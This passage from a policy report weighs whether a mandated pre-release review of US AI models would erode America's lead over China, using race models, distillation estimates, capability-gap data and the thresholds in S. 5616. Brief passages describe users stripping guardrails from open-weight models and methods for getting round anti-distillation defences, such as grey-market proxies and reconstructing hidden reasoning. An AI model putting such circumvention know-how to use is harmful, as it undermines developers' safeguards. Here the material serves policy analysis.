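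So opponents need some other way for a late release to slow training, and the most plausible is by reducing investment. In June 2026, after the administration had held up models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the intervention "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If investors expect the government to delay the most valuable products, they may value the companies less, and the companies may then have less to spend on computers. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, pointed instead to competition, saying that developers improve quickly because they keep leapfrogging each other. Both men were reacting to improvised holds, whereas a fixed window would at least be predictable. Another investor, Mark Pincus, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build with "a moving target".

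For a delay to give China the advantage, Chinese developers also have to keep their pace without new American models to copy. In September, American agencies accused them of extracting capabilities from Claude and GPT through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, delaying an American model's release also makes Chinese developers wait to train on its outputs.

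The capability argument applies better to proposals to slow training itself, and there even Amodei, who wants slower development, accepts it. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he says democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slow down more than that, he says, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk. He wants to widen the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

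**Customers and standards.** The loss of customers and standards to China depends directly on release dates. At the 2025 hearing, Smith said the race would be decided by whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and that 78% of people live in neither America nor China. He said Huawei, the Chinese company that sold much of the world its 5G mobile equipment, showed that whoever arrives first is difficult to replace. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, said countries that struggle to obtain American technology will take what is available, though she was talking about export rules, not release dates.

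The comparison with Huawei is limited because a business that uses a model over the internet can often switch by changing some software, while a phone company has to replace equipment on its towers. Customers that have downloaded an open-weight model and built their own tools around it have more reason to stay with it, and many of them have chosen Chinese models. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, now build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

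But many of these customers may be choosing on price. Kumari cites data suggesting that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Abolishing a 30-day wait would not close that price gap. The wait would do the most damage among customers who want the best model as soon as it exists, and only if a Chinese company had a comparable one ready.

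Trust might also help American sales. Smith wrote in testimony that countries will use American AI "only if they can trust it", which is close to Lehane's argument. It's less clear that an NSA inspection would reassure them, because a foreign government might welcome a safety check but dislike an American intelligence agency having studied the model first, perhaps with a copy of the weights.

Cruz said in 2024 that China was using international standards bodies to get ahead. A release delay would help China there only if those bodies followed market share so closely that a few weeks mattered. American companies can still send engineers to the bodies' meetings while a model is under review.

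Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the NSA would see a new model before any customer did. A waiting period would therefore give at least one intelligence agency earlier access than an immediate public release would. The rest of the government might have to wait, depending on how the law defined release.

Withholding a model from the public can also strengthen a country's defences. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected companies so that they could repair their systems. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told GZERO Media in *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) that America's willingness to hold back such models depends on China being several months from having its own. If China already had one, American companies would face the danger of attacks using it without having a similar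 model to defend themselves. S. 5616 could have hindered this kind of staged release because it would have treated giving the model to the first outside company as deployment.

Some people who take the military stakes most seriously conclude that racing is a mistake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that might lead America to race: artificial superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. It argues that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy. A rival that expects to lose everything if it comes second has good reason to take drastic action before the leader finishes. This argument applies to an all-out race to superintelligence, and people can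 accept it without supporting a waiting period for current chatbots.

### Whether race talk creates the race

Critics reply that talking about AI as a race can make each side less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of part of this idea, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and taking more care makes a team slower.

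There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

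Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

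More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If every team knows every capability, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. Call the margin Δ. The leader sets *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, which is as careful as it can be before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake by taking bigger risks. In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams gamble most. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

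| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that an uninformed team lacks. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large, because adding teams then makes the winner less likely to be one of the weak teams that took risks.

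Cruz's warning about surveillance and coercion encourages Americans to see a Chinese victory as a catastrophe, which corresponds to higher enmity, *e*. Sacks's claim that China is only months behind encourages American companies to believe that the capability gap, Δ, is small. Either belief would make a leader less careful in this model. But Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity and capability as given, so their model isn't evidence that speeches change them. Safety precautions in the model also slow the building of the AI, while an objection window starts after a developer has built one. The model therefore applies more directly to Amodei's pacing than to a release delay.

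Opponents of a wait can use the same model. Suppose two teams have *e* = 1, one leads by 0.2, and each knows the other's capability. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If a law forces the leader, but not its rival, to choose complete safety, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. Anyone who mainly fears a disaster should prefer the law. But *e* = 1 means the leader thinks the rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the law takes away the leader's 20% chance of a good outcome. People who accept the model can therefore still disagree about the law, because they differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

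In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they list include incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater risk of conflict. They accept that the race rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, including China's announcements that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

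Opponents of a wait can build on that concession by arguing that if China already wants to lead, it will keep trying whatever Americans call the contest. Its companies didn't pause after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Ten leading Chinese developers launched 16 models that month, according to a Nikkei count reported by NDTV. But the big American companies also released or updated at least ten, and nobody yet knows what Chinese companies would do if Americans actually slowed down.

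Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal, though largely because his essay said that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and paired cooperation on pacing with continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. In an Associated Press report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said that from Beijing's perspective it wasn't obvious what cooperation on safety would look like while America was restricting China's access to advanced computing.

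Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes the dangers of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. China's minister of state security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks, and the country already has some rules that apply before release. Beijing's objection to being treated as the threat gives critics of race rhetoric some support, but it is weaker evidence about waiting periods. An American objection window would bind American developers and require nothing of China, so Beijing's reasons for rejecting Amodei's package mostly don't apply to it.

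## Whether a release delay shrinks the American lead

An American waiting period would directly delay only American models, but it could shrink the American lead by less than the length of the wait, because Chinese developers learn partly from released American models and would get those later too. Even a short wait could shrink the lead a lot if it applied to every new model and delayed work on the next one. The mathematical model below shows how much each effect matters. Its formulas and worked figures are this report's own arithmetic, not a published forecast.

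### A model of the lead

Suppose the best Chinese models match American models that came out *L* months earlier, and a new law then delays American releases by *d* months. If Chinese progress owed nothing to American models, Chinese developers would keep to their schedule and the lead would fall by the whole of *d*. If they could only copy, they would slip by *d* as well and the lead would stay the same. Let *s* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on released American models, so that Chinese models slip by *s* × *d*. One delay then leaves a public lead of

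*L* − *d* + *sd* = *L* − (1 − *s*)*d*.

The loss happens only once if the review of one model runs alongside work on the next. If each generation has to wait for the release of the one before it, the loss recurs, and after *n* generations the lead is *L* − *n*(1 − *s*)*d*. The table shows the result for a lead of seven months and a delay of one month.

| Serial generations | Lead if *s* = 0 | Lead if *s* = 0.5 | Lead if *s* = 1 |
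|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6.5 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 5.5 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |

The serial case is an extreme, but even when training continues, the developer loses revenue and user feedback during a wait, and either loss could slow the next model a little. The formula leaves out these effects. Developers find faults by watching how customers use a released model, and they pay for computers partly out of sales. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that these losses delay the next model by a fifth of each wait. The sixth model would then come out two months late, and the lead would be five months at *s* = 0 or six at *s* = 0.5.

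How much the lost revenue matters also depends on where it goes. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in a December 2026 analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI, argues that American labs would lose revenue but that it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs. If customers bought later, Chinese companies would gain little, though the American developer would still have less to spend in the meantime.

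The formula also treats the Chinese slippage as immediate. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* observes that Chinese equivalents of American models tend to arrive roughly four to six months after the American launch. Chinese models due in the first weeks of an American delay would mostly be finished already, so the lead would probably shrink by the full *d* at first and regain part of that months later.

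Chinese releases also face official delays. Developers in China have to submit test results to the internet regulator before launching a model. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the China researcher Matt Sheehan predicts that Beijing will add cyber tests to this process. If a Chinese model suddenly reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos, he expects the government would get it first, then selected companies, then the public. Holding back Chinese models this way would offset some of an American delay.

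### How long the lead is

The research organisation Epoch AI has tracked the gap since 2023 with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an overall score for each model's abilities. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released by then and calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averages seven months and has ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

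A gap measured like this grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, then drops suddenly when one comes out. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025. The flagship models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released in November and December scored 145.1 and 144.6, so neither narrowed the gap.

The scores are uncertain too. DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 144.6 has a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the six-point interval covers about five months of progress. At that rate, a 30-day delay amounts to 1.2 points, barely more than the difference that counts as a tie.

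Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this gap roughly tracks the one between the two countries. But a strong American open-weight model would narrow the gap between open and closed models without any Chinese progress.

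The four-month figure also does not fit easily with the scores. The average gap since January was eight points, and at 14 points a year, a gain of that size should take almost seven months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier moves in jumps. When a single American release adds several points, a follower can be eight points behind a model that is only a few months old. People can therefore use the same data to argue that the lead is short or that it is long.

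Britain's AI Security Institute gets a similar range by comparing particular models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes this as a finding about cyber capabilities, so it may not hold for other skills. The finding is particularly relevant to the American AI Security Act because cyber threats are one of the dangers the NSA would look for.

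Other estimates fall in or near the same range. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* puts it at six to eight. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that a gap of three to six months could widen to about nine, because American officials had tightened the rules on renting out chips and American companies had begun blocking distillation.

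The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the American lead had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March 2026. The figure compares the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) and a ByteDance model (1,464) on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the usual reading of these ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This margin is narrow, but it doesn't show how many months ByteDance would need to close it.

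The estimates in months all measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will need to match today's best American model. The two differ whenever the lead is growing or shrinking.

Chinese developers might take eight to ten months to match Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026. ChinaTalk reported that a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI promised an equivalent before the end of 2026, and that the think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. These are forecasts, and the co-founder had a product to promote.

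Mythos also shows why dating models by public release can understate the lead. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Its author therefore adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven months, but calls the addition a personal estimate. A waiting period would make release dates understate the lead even more, because the American model would exist throughout the wait without counting towards the public lead.

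### How much Chinese progress depends on American releases

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has produced the most detailed estimate of China's dependence. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months, based on the available evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model.

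It is tempting to read 6.5 out of 13 as *s* = 0.5. But the estimate is of how far distillation has brought Chinese labs, while *s* measures what they would lose if American releases came later. The same 6.5 months could mean different things depending on how distillation helps:

| How distillation might work | What a one-month American delay does to Chinese models | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Any fairly recent American model gives a fixed boost of 6.5 months | Nothing | 0 |
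| It closes half the distance to the newest released American model | Sets them back half a month | 0.5 |
| Chinese labs follow the newest released model at a fixed distance of 6.5 months | Sets them back a month | 1 |

In the middle row, Chinese labs on their own would be 13 months behind the newest American model, and distillation halves that gap to 6.5 months. If American labs hold the newest model back for a month, the best *released* model is only 12 months ahead of where Chinese labs would be unaided, so distillation gains them six months instead of 6.5. They are then seven months behind the unreleased model and six behind the released one. The public lead has fallen by half a month, which matches the formula for *s* = 0.5.

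On this reading, American labs would have to hold models back for 13 months to lose the public lead completely, which is as long as the lead that computing power alone provides. After a hold that long, the released models would be no better than what Chinese labs could build unaided, so there would be nothing worth copying.

Other estimates also suggest that distillation cuts the American lead by about half. In its own August 2026 report, IFP puts the current lead at about eight months and says that countering distillation could add about seven more, "per a US industry estimate". In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

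The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. American developers, who want the government to act against distillation, supplied one of the numbers. Khan's centre is affiliated with IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*.

The evidence that Chinese companies have tried to copy American models is better than the evidence of how much copying helped them. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. Hindustan Times reports that by September Anthropic was counting more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms in five months. The same article describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples. Those examples came from DeepSeek's own strongest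 model, so the experiment shows that distillation works but not how much American models contribute.

People who build models are less sure that distillation matters so much. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, and says the method is popular because it is far cheaper than hiring human experts. Chinese labs could hire experts at home if they had to, which suggests *s* would fall if American delays became regular enough to plan around. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three companies had used Claude for and called the impact "very mixed".

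Copying may also not be enough for Chinese labs to overtake American ones. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake. The closer a Chinese lab gets to the newest American release, the less it can learn by copying that release. The last month of the lead would therefore be harder to erase than the first, although the formula treats them alike.

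Labs have ways to catch up besides distillation, and a release delay would affect some of them very little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions gossip, staff who change employers and reconstructing methods from public information. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough, as when several labs built reasoning models after OpenAI released o1. If a company announced an impressive result at the start of a waiting period, Chinese labs could start working towards it before they had access to the model.

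### The reply that delay slows China too

A ChinaTalk article argues that America could regulate alone without losing its lead because Chinese labs depend on American ones. It calls this dependence "drafting" rather than "distillation", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Drafting includes buying training data and practice tasks cheaply a few months after American labs paid full price for them. If American companies held back finished models for safety tests, the article argues, Chinese labs would have less to draft from, so the "true gap" between the two countries would probably survive and might even widen.

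In the article's example, drafting is worth about six months to China, and American labs hold their models for an extra six. Chinese labs lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance may not change much. The delay and the loss cancel out if *s* is 1, which leaves the public lead at seven months. If *s* is 0.5, Chinese labs lose only three months and the public lead falls to four. IFP's estimate, on which the article relies, fits 0.5 at least as well as 1.

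ChinaTalk's conclusion is easier to defend for the lead between finished models, released or not. Suppose that lead is nine months, including the extra two for American secrecy. If a six-month hold doesn't slow American development, the lead grows to 12 months at *s* = 0.5, because the hold delays Chinese labs by three months. Any *s* above zero widens this lead. So a delay can shrink the lead that customers see while widening the one that matters to an intelligence agency with early access. An opponent who worries about customers choosing Chinese products can accept ChinaTalk's argument about the true gap and still object to the wait.

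The reply also includes ways of drawing on American labs' work that a release delay wouldn't stop. Chinese labs could still read research papers and buy older training data during the wait, and spies could steal the model. According to IFP, well-resourced groups backed by states can already steal weights, and AI companies can't prevent it. Warner's July bill would require developers to give their weights to the NSA, creating another copy to protect. If China obtained a copy during the review, its labs would have the model before the American public did.

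A more immediate difficulty is that American companies have begun to block distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%. At OpenAI, testers who tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before the new defences and less than 1% afterwards. If Chinese labs can't copy a model after its release, delaying the release doesn't slow them down. So *s* falls, and America loses more of its lead with each month of delay.

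Nobody knows whether the blocks will last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers that offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some of these resellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructed reasoning.

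Coding ability is especially hard to protect. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the developer can see the files it edits and the tests it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and check the code by running it. MiniMax's campaign accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report and concentrated on this kind of work. So *s* may stay higher for coding, and perhaps for the cyber abilities that build on it, than for mathematics.

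If the blocks worked completely, the lead would grow beyond seven months. In the middle row of the table above, ending distillation raises the lead from 6.5 months to 13 and lowers *s* from 0.5 to 0. Six months of accumulated delay would then cut the lead from 13 months to seven. If distillation continued, the same delay would cut it from 6.5 months to 3.5. The delay therefore removes twice as many months from the lead when the blocks work, but leaves a lead twice as long.

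A delay would be most dangerous soon after the blocks took effect, because Chinese labs would keep what they had already learned. CNAS (2026), another think tank, argues that they keep the gains from every generation of American models they distil. The American lead would widen only as Chinese labs fell behind with newer models. Until then, America might have a lead of about seven months and an *s* near zero, the case shown in the worst column of the first table.

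### If computing power drives the lead

IFP's estimate can be used to compare a delay with a change in the supply of chips. A computing ratio of 16 is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. An extra month of American delay, if *s* offsets none of it, would then shrink the lead as much as a fall in the computing ratio from 16 to about 13. Three extra months would shrink it almost as much as halving the ratio.

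IFP's August report says that America and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American companies have access to only about ten times as much. It attributes the difference to approved exports, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services that rent out advanced chips. It cites the White House's assertion that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

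By the same rule of three and a quarter months per doubling, raising the ratio from 10 to 50 would add about seven and a half months to the lead. If distillation then erased half of that gain, nearly four months would remain. IFP similarly estimates that a ratio of well over 100 would add "several months". Even the difference between the two current estimates of the ratio, 10 and 16, amounts to about two months of lead, which is as long as the American AI Security Act's extended review.

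Access to chips seems to limit Chinese labs. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at a Beijing conference named computing capacity and export controls as key obstacles. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company passing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu postponed some releases after Washington tightened the rules on renting chips.

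The conversion is still rough. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls can limit a country's total computing power more easily than they can limit a single training run. Even when chips are scarce nationwide, a determined lab, or a government that helps one, can gather enough to train one excellent model. Chip policy may therefore affect the gap between the best models less than the ratios suggest. Chinese companies can also adapt, as DeepSeek is trying to do by moving to Huawei's chips.

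Some defenders of regulation use America's computing advantage to dismiss the race argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years and that safety rules cost too little to matter by comparison. But the rules it discusses require companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report the results. These impose little or no wait, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to a 90-day waiting period.

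A delay could still do harm even if chips matter more. Congress could tighten the chip rules without imposing a waiting period, which would preserve more of the lead than doing both. Supporters of a waiting period therefore need a further argument, and IFP offers one when it says that a longer lead would make it easier to justify more risk management. They would be giving up part of the lead for safety, which they might consider worthwhile. Anthropic thinks that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Six serial delays of a month each would use up a quarter to half of that, even at *s* = 0.

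### Which windows the evidence can tell apart

The next table applies the formulas to the window lengths in the federal proposals, including the 90 days that regulations might have imposed under S. 5616. It assumes a seven-month lead and 30-day months. It also assumes that the developer has finished its own testing, so the whole window is added delay.

| Window | One delay, *s* = 0 | One delay, *s* = 0.5 | Six serial delays, *s* = 0 | Six serial delays, *s* = 0.5 |
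|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 6.3 months | 6.7 months | 2.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 30 days | 6 months | 6.5 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 45 days | 5.5 months | 6.3 months | China ahead | 2.5 months |
| 60 days | 5 months | 6 months | China ahead | 1 month |
| 90 days | 4 months | 5.5 months | China ahead | China ahead |

If the loss happens only once, none of these windows eliminates a seven-month lead. Even with *s* at 0 and a lead of four months, the bottom of the British range, a single 90-day delay would leave one month. Only Epoch's earlier open-versus-closed estimate of three months is short enough for a 90-day delay to use up entirely. None of these measurements supports a claim that one 30-day review would give China the lead.

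The evidence can't show whether a 30-day wait is noticeably worse than a 21-day one, or 45 days than 30. If the loss happens only once, the difference in each case is half a month at most, while estimates of the lead differ by three months or more. The evidence probably can't distinguish 30 days from 60 either. If Congress passed a 30-day window and the measured gap shrank by a month the following year, nobody could tell whether the law was responsible, because one good Chinese release could have the same effect.

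The results differ clearly only when delays accumulate. Six serial waits of 90 days add up to 18 months, more than the widest gap Epoch has recorded. At *s* = 0.5 the loss is still nine months, more than the average lead. Serial 30-day waits leave at least a month of the average lead even at *s* = 0, though they would erase a lead at the bottom of the British range. Six serial 30-day waits also cause twice the loss of a single 90-day delay, so the number of days in a bill is a poor guide to the total loss unless one knows how much of each wait carries over to the next model.

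Overlap with the developer's own testing could also reduce the added delay. With 40 days of that testing left, six serial 60-day windows would leave the United States three months ahead at *s* = 0, instead of putting China ahead. A 30-day window would add no delay, so the values of *L* and *s* would make no difference.

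## Whether a wait burdens open-weight developers

A wait protects the public more when a model is open, because a developer can't withdraw published weights. It may also burden the developer more, because open projects tend to release often, rely on outside contributors and lead to thousands of modified versions.

### Why an objection has to come before publication

Companies that campaign for open models accept that publication is final. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Taking the files down afterwards would have no practical effect because copies would remain online, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

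MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban imposed after release could still do some good. People download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. The argument is persuasive for businesses, which are unlikely to build a product on a banned model. But an attacker who had downloaded the weights before the ban would still have a working copy.

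Openness also limits the changes a reviewer can usefully demand. The NSA could recommend that the developer of a closed model add a filter for questions about nerve agents, but users of an open model can strip out its guardrails, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't report whether the instructions would work.

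A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, calls this a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Filtering the data may also require retraining the model, so an objection that delays a closed developer by days could delay an open one by months.

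Frequent releases don't necessarily lengthen the delay, because reviews can overlap. If a developer finished a new version every two weeks, a 30-day review would delay each one, but users would still get a new version every two weeks.

The delays add up if outsiders have to use each version before anyone can improve the next. Six rounds of release, feedback and repair, each lasting two weeks, take 84 days. With a 30-day wait in every round, they take 264 days. A closed developer can do more of this work with its own staff, and under S. 5616 it could do so without notifying anyone. An open project that shared a test version with volunteers would be giving access outside its custody, which the bill counts as deployment.

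### Three cases under S. 5616

According to the text that the U.S. Congress published, S. 5616 covers a model only if it passes the threshold of 10^26 operations, is accessible to users in the United States, and is either general-purpose or designed for certain dangerous subjects, such as biology or cyber operations. A developer is anyone who trains, creates or *fine-tunes* such a model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The cases below assume that regulations have added the 90-day wait.

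**A university fine-tunes a small model.** By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, about 1/140 of the bill's threshold of 10^26. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens adds less than a hundred-thousandth to the total. The university can publish the result without waiting, even if it designed the model for biology, because the same threshold applies to specialised models.

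**A start-up modifies a covered open model.** The start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends another 10^21 fine-tuning it to draft insurance letters. That adds only one part in 200,000, but the bill sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning. If the start-up sells access to the new version, it has to run the official evaluation, notify the Commerce Department and wait. It could avoid these requirements by using the model only inside the company, or by selling access to an unmodified copy, since it would then not be a developer.

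The bill appears to count the computation used to train the original model as well as the start-up's own 10^21 operations. It refers to the "total quantity" of computation, and the word "fine-tunes" would have almost no effect if fine-tuning alone had to exceed 10^26 operations. A lawyer for the start-up could still argue that only its own operations count. The bill also doesn't let the start-up rely on a review of the original model. A university that fine-tuned a covered model would be in the same position, because the bill has no exemption for research.

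**A large firm publishes a covered model.** The firm has to wait, because the bill's definition of deployment expressly includes open-source release. Meta, for example, planned in August 2026 to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and would have had to wait if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The bill doesn't specify whether a firm that already sells access to a model needs a second review before publishing the weights. A regulator would have good reason to require one, since safeguards on the firm's servers don't protect a downloaded copy.

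| Who releases what | Operations behind the model | Wait under S. 5616 with a 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| University, fine-tuned small model | 7 × 10^23 | None |
| Start-up, unmodified copy of a covered model | 2 × 10^26 | None |
| Start-up, fine-tuned copy of a covered model | 2 × 10^26 | 90 days |
| Large firm, its own covered model | 2 × 10^26 | 90 days, less any overlap with its own testing |

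The wait is hardest to defend in the start-up's case. The sponsors wrote in the bill that new requirements should not bar new entrants, yet anyone who adjusts a covered model would share the duties of the company that built it. The number of notices could also overwhelm the regulator. Alibaba's Qwen family had 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face in spring 2026, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If a covered American model became equally popular and only 1% of its derivatives required notice, the regulator would receive about 1,500 notices. Its authorised budget of $50 million would allow at most $33,000 for each, even if it reviewed no other models.

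The office could choose to review only a few of them, but all 1,500 developers would still have to run the evaluation. Congress could exempt small amounts of fine-tuning, but removing a model's guardrails also takes very little computation, so the exemption would cover that too. The exemption might still be worth having, since people who remove guardrails to plan an attack are unlikely to notify the government first.

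### What happens to a fixed threshold

As training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold starts to cover smaller companies. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years. The run would cost $25 million after four years and about $3 million after ten. A company that could not afford to train a covered model at first could then train one, though that model might be far from the frontier by then.

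Better training methods have the opposite effect. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train now will take 10^26 in two years and 5 × 10^25 in three. The rule would then not cover an equally dangerous model. Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

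The threshold would already have missed some strong open models in 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had passed 10^26 operations by 20 October, and the largest took about 2 × 10^25 to train. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but many Chinese developers save computation with designs that use only a small part of the network for each task.

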